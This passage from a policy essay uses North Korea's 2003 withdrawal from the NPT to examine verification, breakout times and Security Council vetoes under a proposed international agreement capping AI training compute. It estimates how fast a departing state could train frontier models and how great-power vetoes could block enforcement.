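| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and forbidden research | Interviews yes, whistleblowers no | Leaks and defections, at greater personal risk | Familiar methods with unpredictable results |
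| National technical means (satellites and other remote sensing) | Large buildings, their heat and their power supply | No | Nearly everything | Good for very large sites, doubtful for small ones |

The register would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the sixteen-H100 limit. States would file it within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors supervised their destruction, because otherwise a state could write off working chips as scrap. After a state left the agreement, its last register would be a good guide for a few weeks, then become less reliable as the state moved its hardware.

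Supply-chain tracking would survive a withdrawal better, because most of the chain lies outside the states that buy the chips. Two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC likely runs the process used to make most AI chips at only two or three plants. A state that imports its chips can't end this monitoring by leaving. Its existing chips would also age, since AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years. But a state that makes its own chips could stop reporting, and China is building a domestic chip industry.

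Inspectors would come closest to providing what the IAEA's samples did in 1992, because they could rerun a declared computing job and check whether it gives the declared result. They would need the host country's invitation to do this. The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours, but the agreement's Executive Council must approve these by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites while still a member in good standing.

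Devices could do some of the inspectors' work. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so a meter on the network cables helps to distinguish the two. Slow cables could even make large-scale training impractical. But a departing state can unplug the meter and buy faster cables. Mechanisms built into the chips might be harder to remove, and some designs would let others switch the chips off remotely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that chips able to resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. They conclude that until such chips exist, either inspectors must be in the building or the chips there must be switched off.

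AI researchers are a useful source of information because the field is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview many of them, possibly with an official from the researchers' government in the room. These interviews would end when the country withdrew. Whistleblowers could still come forward, since they don't need a government's permission, and the draft would offer them and their families asylum.

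North Korea may show how much such a source can reveal. Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2002* lists a Japanese newspaper report that a defector from the enrichment programme had described a facility's location to South Korea, which passed the details to Washington in January 2002. The newspaper relied on unnamed diplomats, so the story may be wrong. If it is right, the defector's account didn't resolve much, since American intelligence was still unsure of the programme's location in 2007.

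### A visible building and an invisible run

National technical means are the only layer of verification that would survive an exit almost intact. Baker notes that under some arms control treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union tracked each other's ready-to-use nuclear weapons without any inspections, using satellites and presumably spies. That approach works for large objects that one can count from above.

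Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100 chips would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. These are informed judgments, but nobody has yet tested them against a government that was trying to hide a site.

Those sizes are less reassuring given the proposed cap. At the speeds used earlier, 10,000 H100s would complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, 1,000 in a month, and 100 in about nine and a half months. So a state could break the strictest cap within a year at a site that satellites would probably miss. Larger runs would be harder to hide. A GPT-4-scale run would take about two months on 10,000 chips and about nineteen months on 1,000. Remote sensing alone could therefore support a looser cap than the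 one in the MIRI draft, though algorithmic progress would reduce that advantage.

Even once a data centre has been found, images from above can't show what it is being used for, as with the building with the blue roof. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 15 megawatts whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Its pattern of power use may give a hint, but an operator who knows that others are watching can disguise the pattern by running dummy jobs.

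A trained model is even harder to track than the work that produced it. It consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A trillion weights take up one or two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. North Korea's plutonium was in thousands of radioactive rods that somebody had to lift, transport and dissolve, whereas someone can send a copy of a model's weights abroad over a cable and leave the original in place.

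Inspectors would find it harder to recover from an interruption in AI monitoring than in nuclear monitoring. The events of December 2002 broke the IAEA's "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where nuclear material had been. The agency wanted to put its cameras back and measure the material again, which could have repaired much of the damage because a count would show whether any fuel rods were missing. After a similar gap at a data centre, inspectors might count every chip, find them all in place and still not know what the chips had done in the meantime or who held a copy of the result. A month without monitoring can be long enough to finish a training run, and no later inspection would reliably reveal it.

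The MIRI draft partly guards against this. The technical body that administers the agreement could demand saved copies of the model from every monitored training run, including the final version. Other states would then know how good the departing state's best declared model was when monitoring stopped, but would learn nothing about hidden models.

### Should interference with monitoring trigger a response?

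North Korea announced its withdrawal twenty days after it first cut the seals. In between, on 6 January, the IAEA's Board met and demanded that it readmit the inspectors. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said he would report the country to the Security Council if it remained defiant, according to PBS (2003). In effect, the agency responded to the interference by asking again for cooperation. If the treaty had treated cutting seals on nuclear material as grounds for a response agreed in advance, other states could have begun that response on 21 December.

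Twenty days made little difference with North Korea, which didn't test a bomb for almost four years, but they could matter a great deal in AI because 1,000 chips could get through most of a forbidden run in that time. There is therefore a stronger reason in an AI agreement than in the NPT to make loss of monitoring a trigger, even if the state has said nothing about leaving. The MIRI draft partly does this. If the technical body can't get sufficient assurance about how a set of chips is being used, the chips must be powered off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off.

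The obvious objection is that such a trigger would go off by mistake, because equipment breaks. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, and if one camera in a hundred failed each year, cameras alone would cause more than one false alarm a month. Data centres lose power, and technicians unplug the wrong cable. A rival could also use a cyberattack to cause a fault on purpose and make another state look guilty.

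Disputes over monitoring equipment are harder to deal with than faults in it, and the events of December 2002 began as a dispute. North Korea argued that the seals and cameras were there to monitor the freeze, which it had agreed with the United States and not with the IAEA, and that the freeze was over because oil deliveries had stopped. The argument was not absurd. The IAEA accepted that it was moving from monitoring a freeze to ordinary safeguards and needed time to decide which seals and cameras could go. On 21 December, the day North Korea began cutting seals, the IAEA sent it a list of the equipment that had to stay. A rule that punished the removal of any seal would have covered some that the IAEA might have removed anyway. But North Korea ignored the list and cut the seals on the spent fuel a day later, and no reading of the Agreed Framework released that fuel from safeguards.

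Governments can meet much of this objection by drawing up the list in advance and making the first response mild. If a camera or meter on the list stopped working, the operator would have to turn off the affected chips until inspectors had repaired it, with no finding of guilt. An honest state would lose some computing time, but a refusal to turn off the chips would show that the problem wasn't broken equipment, and other governments could then move on to sanctions. Satellites are useful here because they have a fair chance of detecting whether a large data centre is running at all, although they can't detect what it is computing.

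The rule would still be disruptive, because hospitals and banks may depend on the data centre, and their governments would press for exceptions. It would also do nothing about small hidden sites, which have no cameras. And it would miss a state that gradually restricts inspectors, as North Korea did in 1993, when the seals were intact but the inspectors could see less and less. To catch that, the agreement would need a second trigger based on the inspectors' own judgment that they can no longer give assurance, like the one the IAEA's director general reported to his Board in December 1993. A state could contest such a judgment more easily than a camera failure, and the dispute would take time. The MIRI draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, which is already longer than 10,000 chips need to break the cap, so the chips would have to be off during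 the dispute.

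## How fast could a departing state break out?

North Korea had its reactor running within four weeks of announcing its exit in January 2003. By its own account it had separated enough plutonium for several bombs within six months, and it tested a bomb after 45 months. Any of these intervals could count as its breakout time, so other governments had as little as four weeks or as long as 45 months to act, depending on which one is used. The endpoint is even less clear for AI, because nobody has agreed what would be equivalent to a bomb.

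### Four weeks, six months or 45 months

North Korea announced on 6 February 2003 that its small reactor at Yongbyon was operating. American officials confirmed this on 27 February, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Restarts Reactor; IAEA Sends Resolution to UN*. The restart openly broke the Agreed Framework, but in the short run it did little to bring North Korea closer to a bomb. The reactor makes about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the fuel must cool for some months before a chemical plant can separate out the plutonium.

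The 8,000 rods that North Korea had unloaded in 1994 had cooled long ago. *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2006* (Albright and Brannan, 2006) estimates that the rods held 27 to 29 kilograms of plutonium. In January 2004, officials at Yongbyon told Hecker that they had processed all the rods continuously from mid-January to the end of June 2003. They claimed that the plant could process 375 kilograms of uranium a day with shifts around the clock, according to Hecker's testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea* (2004). At that rate, the 50 tonnes of uranium in the rods would take about four and a half months to process, so the claimed dates are possible.

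North Korea's claims about when it finished reprocessing are also unproven. In April 2003, North Korean officials said the work was complete, but the Congressional Research Service (2003) noted in July that few people believed them. When KCNA (2003) announced in October that the campaign had ended in June, US Secretary of State Colin Powell replied that this was the third such claim and that he had no evidence to confirm it (PBS 2003). Hecker saw that the storage pond was empty but couldn't establish that the rods had been reprocessed. Albright and Brannan concluded that North Korea had separated 20 to 28 kilograms of plutonium, but dated the separation only to 2003 and 2004.

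The start of the campaign is in doubt too. American satellites detected activity throughout January 2003 that looked like the removal of the rods, according to a New York Times report cited in the Nautilus Institute's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook*. But Powell said on 25 February that North Korea had not yet begun to move them to the separation plant. At the claimed capacity, even a campaign that began on 25 February would have ended in early July, within days of the date North Korea gave.

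The plutonium for a single bomb would have been ready much sooner. If the rods yielded 25 to 30 kilograms in all, the plant would have produced its first 8 kilograms, the IAEA's planning figure for one bomb, in five or six weeks. It would have reached that amount between late February and early April 2003, though this estimate relies on North Korea's own description of its plant.

North Korea then waited until October 2006 to test. The test used about 5 or 6 kilograms of plutonium, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Nikitin, 2013). The three-year gap does not show how long it takes to design a bomb. Nikitin reports that many experts consider building a weapon relatively easy once a state has the material, and North Korea had political reasons to wait, since it was in talks with five other governments from August 2003. But Hecker told his hosts that a deterrent requires the ability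 to make plutonium metal, build a device from it and fit the device to a delivery system, and that he had seen evidence only of the ability to make the metal.

North Korea may have finished its breakout before it left the treaty. Powell said in December 2002 that it had "a couple of nuclear weapons" and had had them for years. That belief depended on the plutonium from 1989, and CIA officials told Albright and Brannan only that there was a better than even chance that North Korea had separated it. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy*, a Congressional Research Service report by Larry Niksch, instead uses the phrase "nuclear breakout" for the tests of 2006. North Korea's breakout therefore took anywhere from no time to almost four years, depending on whether it ended when the country had weapons or when it tested them.

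Separated plutonium is the most useful of these end points for a government deciding when it must act. Before separation, the plutonium is inside thousands of radioactive fuel rods at a known site. Afterwards it fits in a few small containers that could be anywhere in the country, so inspectors can't be relied on to find it, nor an air strike to destroy it.

By this measure, the stored rods saved North Korea about two years. Without them, it would have had to run its reactor for about 16 months to make 8 kilograms of plutonium, wait perhaps five months for the fuel to cool, and then process the whole core, because the plutonium is spread thinly through all of it. It would have had its first 8 kilograms around the spring of 2005 instead of the spring of 2003.

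### AI has no equivalent of 8 kilograms

The IAEA's planning figure, called a "significant quantity", is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into bomb parts. For spent reactor fuel, the estimate is one to three months. Inspectors can use the quantity and the time to work out how often they need to visit.

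Some critics think the unit is too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which suggest that even a state with little technical skill could make a one-kiloton bomb from 3 kilograms of plutonium. If so, North Korea could have had enough for a bomb after about two weeks of processing instead of five or six. That difference matters a lot to a planner, but both sides still measure kilograms of plutonium, and their figures differ by a factor of less than three.

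Nothing comparable exists for AI. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training compute would produce a particularly dangerous model, so they set their cap low, at 10^24 FLOP. Some models already in use exceed it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a month later, took about 4.6 × 10^26, more than a hundred times as much. A model's danger also depends on its target, whereas 8 kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb whoever the enemy is. A model that can break into badly defended computer networks may fail against well-defended ones.

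A worked example shows how far apart the possible end points are. This is arithmetic, not a forecast. Suppose a departing state has 100,000 H100s, training at the speed used earlier:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

Dividing 10^24 by this rate gives 25,000 seconds, so the state would pass the cap, and be in breach, in about seven hours. A run on the scale of Grok 3 would take 11.5 million seconds, or about 133 days, so for the next four months the state would have nothing better than a model that the public could already use in 2025.

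The time it takes to cross the legal limit is thus a poor measure of breakout. A low cap is still useful because it gives inspectors something to detect long before training becomes dangerous. If danger starts somewhere above Grok 3, other governments could still respond in time after the first seven hours. If better methods than xAI had make training dangerous below that level, the 133 days shrink as well.

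### Chips, buildings and power

A state that wants a decisive capability has to obtain chips, house and power them, train a model, and put the model to use. The steps can overlap; for example, the state can build a data center while the chips are on order. How many steps remain when it withdraws depends on what the agreement allowed to stay in the country.

If the agreement merely monitors chips that are already installed, the only steps left for a departing state are training and use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that their own proposal, by leaving chips in place, may make breakout too fast for others to intervene. They answer that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement should be enough. That depends on how quickly governments respond, and North Korea's case is not encouraging on that point.

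If the state still has to buy and house its chips, its speed depends largely on how long construction takes. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses Epoch AI data to work out how long an agreement's notice period should be. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took around 4 months, and the fastest planned one-gigawatt site, which would use roughly the output of a large nuclear power station, is due to take 12 months. Quartz (2026) identifies the 12-month project as xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis.

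These are records and targets, so they show what is possible rather than what is usual. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites on Epoch AI's map take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI says it dates each milestone to the earliest point at which a site is expected to have reached it, which if anything makes the builds look quicker than they are. Ordinary projects take longer. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that in most American markets the shell of a data centre alone takes 18 to 24 months, and the average wait for a power connection is four years.

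A government in a hurry could move faster than the commercial averages by skipping permits, cutting off other electricity users and putting the chips in an existing building. Power would be a minor obstacle at the scale of the worked example, because 100,000 H100s draw about 150 megawatts with their servers and cooling. The figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* imply that this is less than half a percent of Britain's generating capacity. A demand of 30 gigawatts, which Epoch AI also considers, would take up about 90% of that capacity, so a breakout on that scale would be far easier for the United States or China than for any other country.

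Obtaining chips is the harder part for most countries. At the price that Scher and colleagues give, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion. Many governments could afford that, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes lengthy negotiations and deliveries even for companies that want tens of thousands of chips. A state that had just left an AI agreement would probably lose its foreign suppliers and have to smuggle chips or make its own. All the build times above assume that the hardware arrives, so they are close to a minimum for a state under an embargo.

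If the agreement has removed or disabled the chips, how fast a state could break out depends on whether anyone can still make more. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if both the existing chips and the supply chain were gone. They don't propose going that far, because their draft agreement lets people keep using present-day AI. If the chips are only switched off and remain in a building the state controls, outsiders may have only as long to respond as it takes to switch them back on.

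The table adds up the fastest cases for a training run on the scale of Grok 3. It assumes that the site built in four months holds 100,000 H100s, that a gigawatt powers about 670,000 of them, and that the chips arrive by the time the building is ready.

| Position on the day of the exit | Time before training starts | Training time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips installed and merely monitored | Almost none | 133 days | About 4½ months |
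| Chips to be bought and housed, fastest build so far | 4 months | 133 days | About 8½ months |
| Chips to be bought and housed, fastest planned gigawatt site | 12 months | About 20 days | Nearly 13 months |
| Chips and their supply chain removed | Perhaps a decade or more | Depends on the new chips | Perhaps a decade or more |

At this scale, the smaller site finishes training while the larger one is still under construction. With a target ten times higher, the gigawatt site would finish first, taking about a year and a half in all, compared with about four years for the smaller site. But few states could pay for a gigawatt of servers, which costs about $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Any state would also struggle to hide a site that size.

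None of the totals includes the time needed to put the trained model to use. Developers usually spend further time teaching a new model to follow instructions and use tools, then testing it. Any delay after that depends on the model's purpose, since one that finds weaknesses in other countries' computer systems can start as soon as it runs, while a better missile designed by a model still has to be built. Nobody has a good estimate of how long this step takes, and planners would be unwise to count on the extra time. The finished weights fit on a portable drive, so the end of training, like the separation of plutonium, is the last point at which outsiders know roughly where the dangerous material is.

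### Running the models that already exist

A departing state might break out without the new training run assumed so far, by running many copies of its existing models on AI research. Many existing models exceed the proposed cap, and the MIRI draft would let people keep using them.

The chips in the worked example could start running about half a million copies of a model on the day of the exit. A model writes in tokens, which are fragments of words, and each token takes roughly two operations for every weight in use. A model that uses 200 billion weights at a time therefore needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token. Chips usually work less efficiently when they write than when they train, so this estimate assumes they reach 10% of their peak. The 100,000 chips would then produce about 25 million tokens a second, enough for half a million copies writing at 50 tokens a second each.

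Half a million copies could in principle find more efficient training methods, use them to train a better model on the same chips, and set that model to work on the next improvement. Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, such a loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. In the independent forecasts they cite, the median date for AI reaching that ability falls between 2028 and 2033. If a model with that ability already exists when a state leaves, the 133 days in the table are no longer a reliable minimum.

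Evidence that the threshold may be close comes mainly from the companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. A departing state with a model of similar quality could use it to do AI research, and no embargo could take it away.

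There are good reasons to discount these numbers. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The share of work Claude leads also differs from the gain in speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At a share of 90% it would go ten times as fast, so most of the acceleration would come late, when little human work was left. This calculation is crude, because AI may also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have attempted, but it explains how a company can automate a quarter of its research without a dramatic, visible jump in the pace of progress.

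Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. A self-sustaining loop would maintain its pace through its own improvements, without a growing supply of chips and people. This matters more for a departing state than for a company. Anthropic can buy more chips when it needs them for research. A state under embargo would have to rely on better methods alone, and running its half a million AI copies would take up chips that those copies needed for their experiments.

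Even a loop that isn't self-sustaining could shorten breakout, mainly for states with few chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen threefold each year. If AI researchers doubled that pace, the threefold gain would take six months. A state with 10,000 H100s would need about 1,330 days for a Grok 3-scale run with the old methods. If it spent six months on research first, it would finish in about 630 days in total. A state with 100,000 chips would gain nothing by waiting, because it could finish the run in 133 days, before the research was done. Waiting would help this state only if research went more than four times as fast as in the past.

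Based on the evidence from 2026, existing models would probably not shorten a breakout from months to days, but they would make one possible for more states, including states whose data centres are small enough to hide. I would not rely on that judgment for long, because the share of automated work has been rising quickly.

### What would a research ban change?

The compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year, so any fixed cap would limit capability less over time. Training a model as capable as Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2025. If the trend continued, someone could train an equally capable model within the 10^24 FLOP cap after about five and a half years, without any state breaching or leaving the agreement. The trend is an average, and progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind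 most current language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold by itself.

An effective ban on this kind of research would keep the breakout time from shrinking after the agreement's first day. If a state with 100,000 monitored chips left after five years of a perfect ban, it would still need 133 days to train a model like Grok 3. Without the ban, threefold efficiency gains each year would cut the compute required by a factor of 243, and training would take about 13 hours. The real difference would be smaller, because the cap itself would slow research that depends on large experiments. Over several years, though, the ban could matter as much as the limit on chips.

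Once the state left, the ban would no longer bind it, and its researchers could resume their work. They would have less recent practice and start from methods several years old, but they would also have whatever models they had kept. To protect breakout time, the ban would therefore have to cover research by AI systems as well as by people. Otherwise a member could let its models search for better methods, store the results and use them after leaving.

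Checking this would be difficult. The MIRI draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers. It would also have inspectors look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs it permits, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. Inspectors would catch a state this way only if it used its discovery before leaving. As models take over more of the research, fewer people need to know about it, so there are fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

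## Who would respond, and could a great power block them?

A long breakout time only helps if other governments use it to respond. In 1961, when arms negotiators were mostly debating how to detect violations, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in his essay *After Detection—What?* that detection alone deters nobody. A government considering cheating asks what it would lose if caught, and it may expect to lose little, because the evidence may be ambiguous and other governments may prefer a damaged treaty to none. North Korea's openly announced exit tested this argument directly.

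Work on AI agreements still focuses on detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, covers the technical mechanisms but not the institution that would judge and penalise violations.

### What the Security Council did

The NPT's drafters wanted the UN Security Council to respond to withdrawals. Bunn and Rhinelander write in *NPT Withdrawal* that American and Soviet negotiators took most of the exit clause from the 1963 test-ban treaty, but added that a departing state must send its notice and its reasons to the Council. When Brazil complained that this would limit the right to leave, the Soviet delegate agreed that it would, and pointed to the Council's responsibility for international peace. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force against a threat to the peace, and Bunn and Rhinelander argue that it could even forbid a withdrawal.

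The Council has fifteen members. A resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it by voting against it.

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May 1993 | Resolution 825, asking North Korea to stay in the treaty and admit inspectors | Adopted 13–0; China and Pakistan abstained |
| 9 April 2003 | A statement condemning the exit | No vote, no statement |
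| 15 July 2006 | Resolution 1695, against the missile programme | Adopted 15–0 |
| 14 October 2006 | Resolution 1718, binding sanctions after the first nuclear test | Adopted 15–0 |
| 26 May 2022 | Tighter sanctions after missile launches | 13–2; China and Russia vetoed it |
| 28 March 2024 | Another year for the panel monitoring the sanctions | 13–1; Russia vetoed it, China abstained |

In April 1993 the IAEA's Board voted 28 to 2 to report North Korea to the UN Security Council. China voted against but could not block the decision, because no member of the Board has a veto. In the Council, China could veto a resolution. Bunn and Rhinelander write that the other four permanent members and most of the elected ones seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no weapons. China objected, so Resolution 825 only called on North Korea to cooperate and did not mention sanctions.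 China then abstained from the vote (United Nations 1993).

The Council came closer to sanctions in June 1994, after North Korea had jumbled the reactor's fuel rods. Until then, the Council had reaffirmed that the safeguards agreement was binding and asked the IAEA to pursue compliance, according to the United Nations' *Asia and the Pacific* (1994). In mid-June the United States proposed sanctions in stages, beginning with an arms embargo. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. Former US president Jimmy Carter was in Pyongyang that week and came back with a North Korean offer to freeze the programme, so Washington dropped the proposal, and it remains unknown whether China would have vetoed it.

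On 12 February 2003, a month after North Korea announced its exit, the IAEA's Board reported the country to the UN Security Council again. This time 31 members voted in favour, including China, and only Russia and Cuba abstained. The Council's permanent members then consulted for several weeks, during which China and Russia objected to the Council's involvement (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*). The Council met on 9 April, 89 days after the announcement. The United States wanted it to condemn the exit, but China blocked this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Balks at U.S. Bid to Condemn N. Korea* (2003). The Council's president told reporters that members had expressed concern and planned no more talks on the matter that month (RFE/RL, 2003).

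### A threat leaves no record

No permanent member cast a veto on North Korea before May 2022, so counting only cast vetoes would miss any obstruction of the Council by the great powers during the years when North Korea left the treaty and built its bomb.

The threat of a veto takes effect before the vote, while governments are still negotiating the text. The sponsors weaken their draft or drop it, so the objecting state never has to vote against it in public. In July 2006, after North Korea launched several missiles, China threatened to veto a Japanese draft that invoked Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter that deals with binding measures. The sponsors removed the reference, and the Council adopted Resolution 1695 unanimously. China didn't need its veto to block a Council statement in April 2003, because such statements require the agreement of all fifteen members.

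In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported on sanctions violations, and the panel closed at the end of April. Russia could not lift the sanctions themselves, because repeal also needs a vote and the United States could veto it. But the panel needed a new mandate every year, so Russia could end it alone. By then North Korea was supplying Russia with ammunition for its war in Ukraine, and it later sent troops. Britain told the Council in April 2026 that North Korea had launched about 80 ballistic missiles since the veto (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia's veto of the Panel of Experts was a calculated move*). The panel had never stopped launches either, so its absence probably matters more for tracking who breaks the sanctions. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have set up their own monitoring team, which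 can publish findings but has no authority from the Council. At the April 2026 meeting Russia and China called for easing the sanctions, as The Dong-Ilbo's *Moscow, Beijing back Pyongyang at UN sanctions meeting* (2026) reports.

A veto therefore preserves the status quo. China's veto power helped North Korea in 2003, when there were no sanctions, but after 2006 the American veto power kept the sanctions in place.

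### Why China and Russia held back

China said in April 2003 that a Security Council statement would complicate diplomacy, and a Russian official warned that Council action could make the situation worse (VOA). These concerns had some basis. North Korea had repeatedly said that it would regard sanctions as a declaration of war, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Security Council refuses to condemn North Korea*. The United States was invading Iraq at the time, and a North Korean commentary in March had spoken of avoiding "the miserable fate of Iraq" (Acronym Institute). China also had reasons it was less willing to state publicly. If North Korea collapsed, China could expect refugees and perhaps an American ally on its border.

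Ford offers a harsher explanation, that Russia and China don't mind proliferation as long as it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. This fits Russia's conduct since 2022 better than it fits the years from 2006 to 2017, when both countries voted for every sanctions resolution on North Korea, including some that cut deeply into Chinese trade. It seems more likely that they put stability on the peninsula first, and that North Korea's tests made that priority harder to defend.

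The veto only partly explains the weak response to North Korea's withdrawal in 2003. The United States asked the Security Council only for a condemnation, and Secretary of State Powell was stressing diplomacy the same day. Without China's objection, the Council would have issued a critical statement, which North Korea would probably have ignored.

### Forty-five months, or five days

North Korea announced its exit on 10 January 2003, and the Security Council took 45 months (1,373 days) to agree on binding sanctions, which it imposed on 14 October 2006. Some governments acted earlier on their own. The United States had stopped the oil deliveries before the exit, and the consortium building the two promised reactors suspended work in December 2003. The sanctions did not end the programme, and North Korea carried out another nuclear test in 2009.

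Yet the Council acted only five days after the test, so its procedures can be fast. It took 45 months for an event to occur that China and Russia accepted as sufficient grounds for action.

An AI agreement could not work on that timetable. In the earlier worked example, a state with 100,000 H100s needed about 133 days for its training run. If other states responded as slowly as they did in 2003, the run would be two-thirds finished when they first met, and the state could complete ten such runs before they imposed sanctions. A five-day response would come with most of the run still to go, but states responded that quickly only after a nuclear explosion, which seismometers detected around the world. A training run produces no comparable signal, and the first public sign of a dangerous model might be its use.

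### When the departing state has its own veto

North Korea had to rely on China's protection, and in October 2006 China stopped providing it. The two leading AI developers, the United States and China, have vetoes of their own. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) lists among the lessons of the nuclear regime that states with a Security Council veto can shield themselves or their allies from sanctions. The UN Charter requires a state to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but not from votes on sanctions or force. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. If the United States or China left an AI agreement, it could likewise block sanctions or force against itself for as long as it liked.

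The draft by Scher and colleagues creates an Executive Council of the United States and China, which other states could join later. The Council would need consensus to decide on challenge inspections, find violations, order states to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Each member could also veto the technical body's decisions. Nothing in the draft suspends a member's vote when it gives notice of withdrawal, so a departing great power would apparently still vote on its own case.

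Scher and colleagues compare this council to the IAEA's Board, but the Board has 35 members and outvoted China in 1993. They also model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the opposite default. Under that treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. An AI agreement could copy this rule. It is untested, since no state has ever requested such an inspection, and a great power could still turn inspectors away at the gate. But other governments would learn more from a public refusal than from a blocked request, which may show only that two rivals disagree.

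Barring a suspect from voting on its own case doesn't work in a council of two, because if China had to abstain, the United States would decide alone. The rule would make sense only once the council included several states that neither country controls.

### Does permission to act alone remove the blockage?

The draft lets parties act without prior approval from its Executive Council. Any party with credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence, or is about to, may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. These must be proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, milder measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council must come first. The acting state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to treat the action as a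 provocation, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards.

This would shorten the response time, possibly to days, and a veto would no longer guarantee safety. But suppose American intelligence finds what looks like an unregistered data centre in China. Washington requests an inspection, then a finding of violation, and China blocks both. The United States can then impose its own sanctions, sabotage the site or bomb it. If it bombs the site and the evidence turns out to be wrong, the Executive Council can't condemn the attack without American consent. The same is true with the countries swapped, so either country can stop the council from judging its conduct but can't stop the other from attacking.

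Under the draft, a leading power could therefore block the establishment of the facts rather than the decision to act. This is a weakness, because nobody could make an independent finding like the IAEA's in 1993 against either leading power without that power's agreement.

The threshold for action is also low. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. The chips in the worked example would pass those limits within hours, while training a model far weaker than some already on the market. The proportionality requirement should rule out an air strike at that point, but the state considering the strike would be the first to judge whether it was proportionate.

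Scher and colleagues argue that countries will defend themselves regardless of a treaty's terms, and that stating the consequences openly strengthens deterrence. They have a point, because a government that knows which acts invite sabotage can avoid them. But their precedents for force are strikes on Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025, and neither country had nuclear weapons. Countries have held back in cases where the target did have them. In 1969 Soviet officials sounded out Washington about a strike on China's young nuclear programme but did not go ahead, and nobody has bombed Yongbyon since North Korea's first nuclear test.

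The attack on Iran also shows the drawbacks of using force. Since the strikes of June 2025, inspectors have been unable to verify what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. By September 2026, a wider war had lasted more than six months and reached a stalemate, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*. An attacker would be even less sure of having eliminated an AI system, because bombs can destroy a data centre without destroying a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

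A state that leaves an AI agreement so that it can build more powerful systems presumably thinks others exaggerate the danger. It would see a strike on its data centres as ordinary aggression, perhaps as the start of a larger war, and the promise not to retaliate would lapse or look worthless. A threat to bomb is believable against a small state that both the United States and China want to stop. The two countries could believably threaten each other with sabotage and trade restrictions, but hardly with air strikes.

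### Could negotiators take the veto away in advance?

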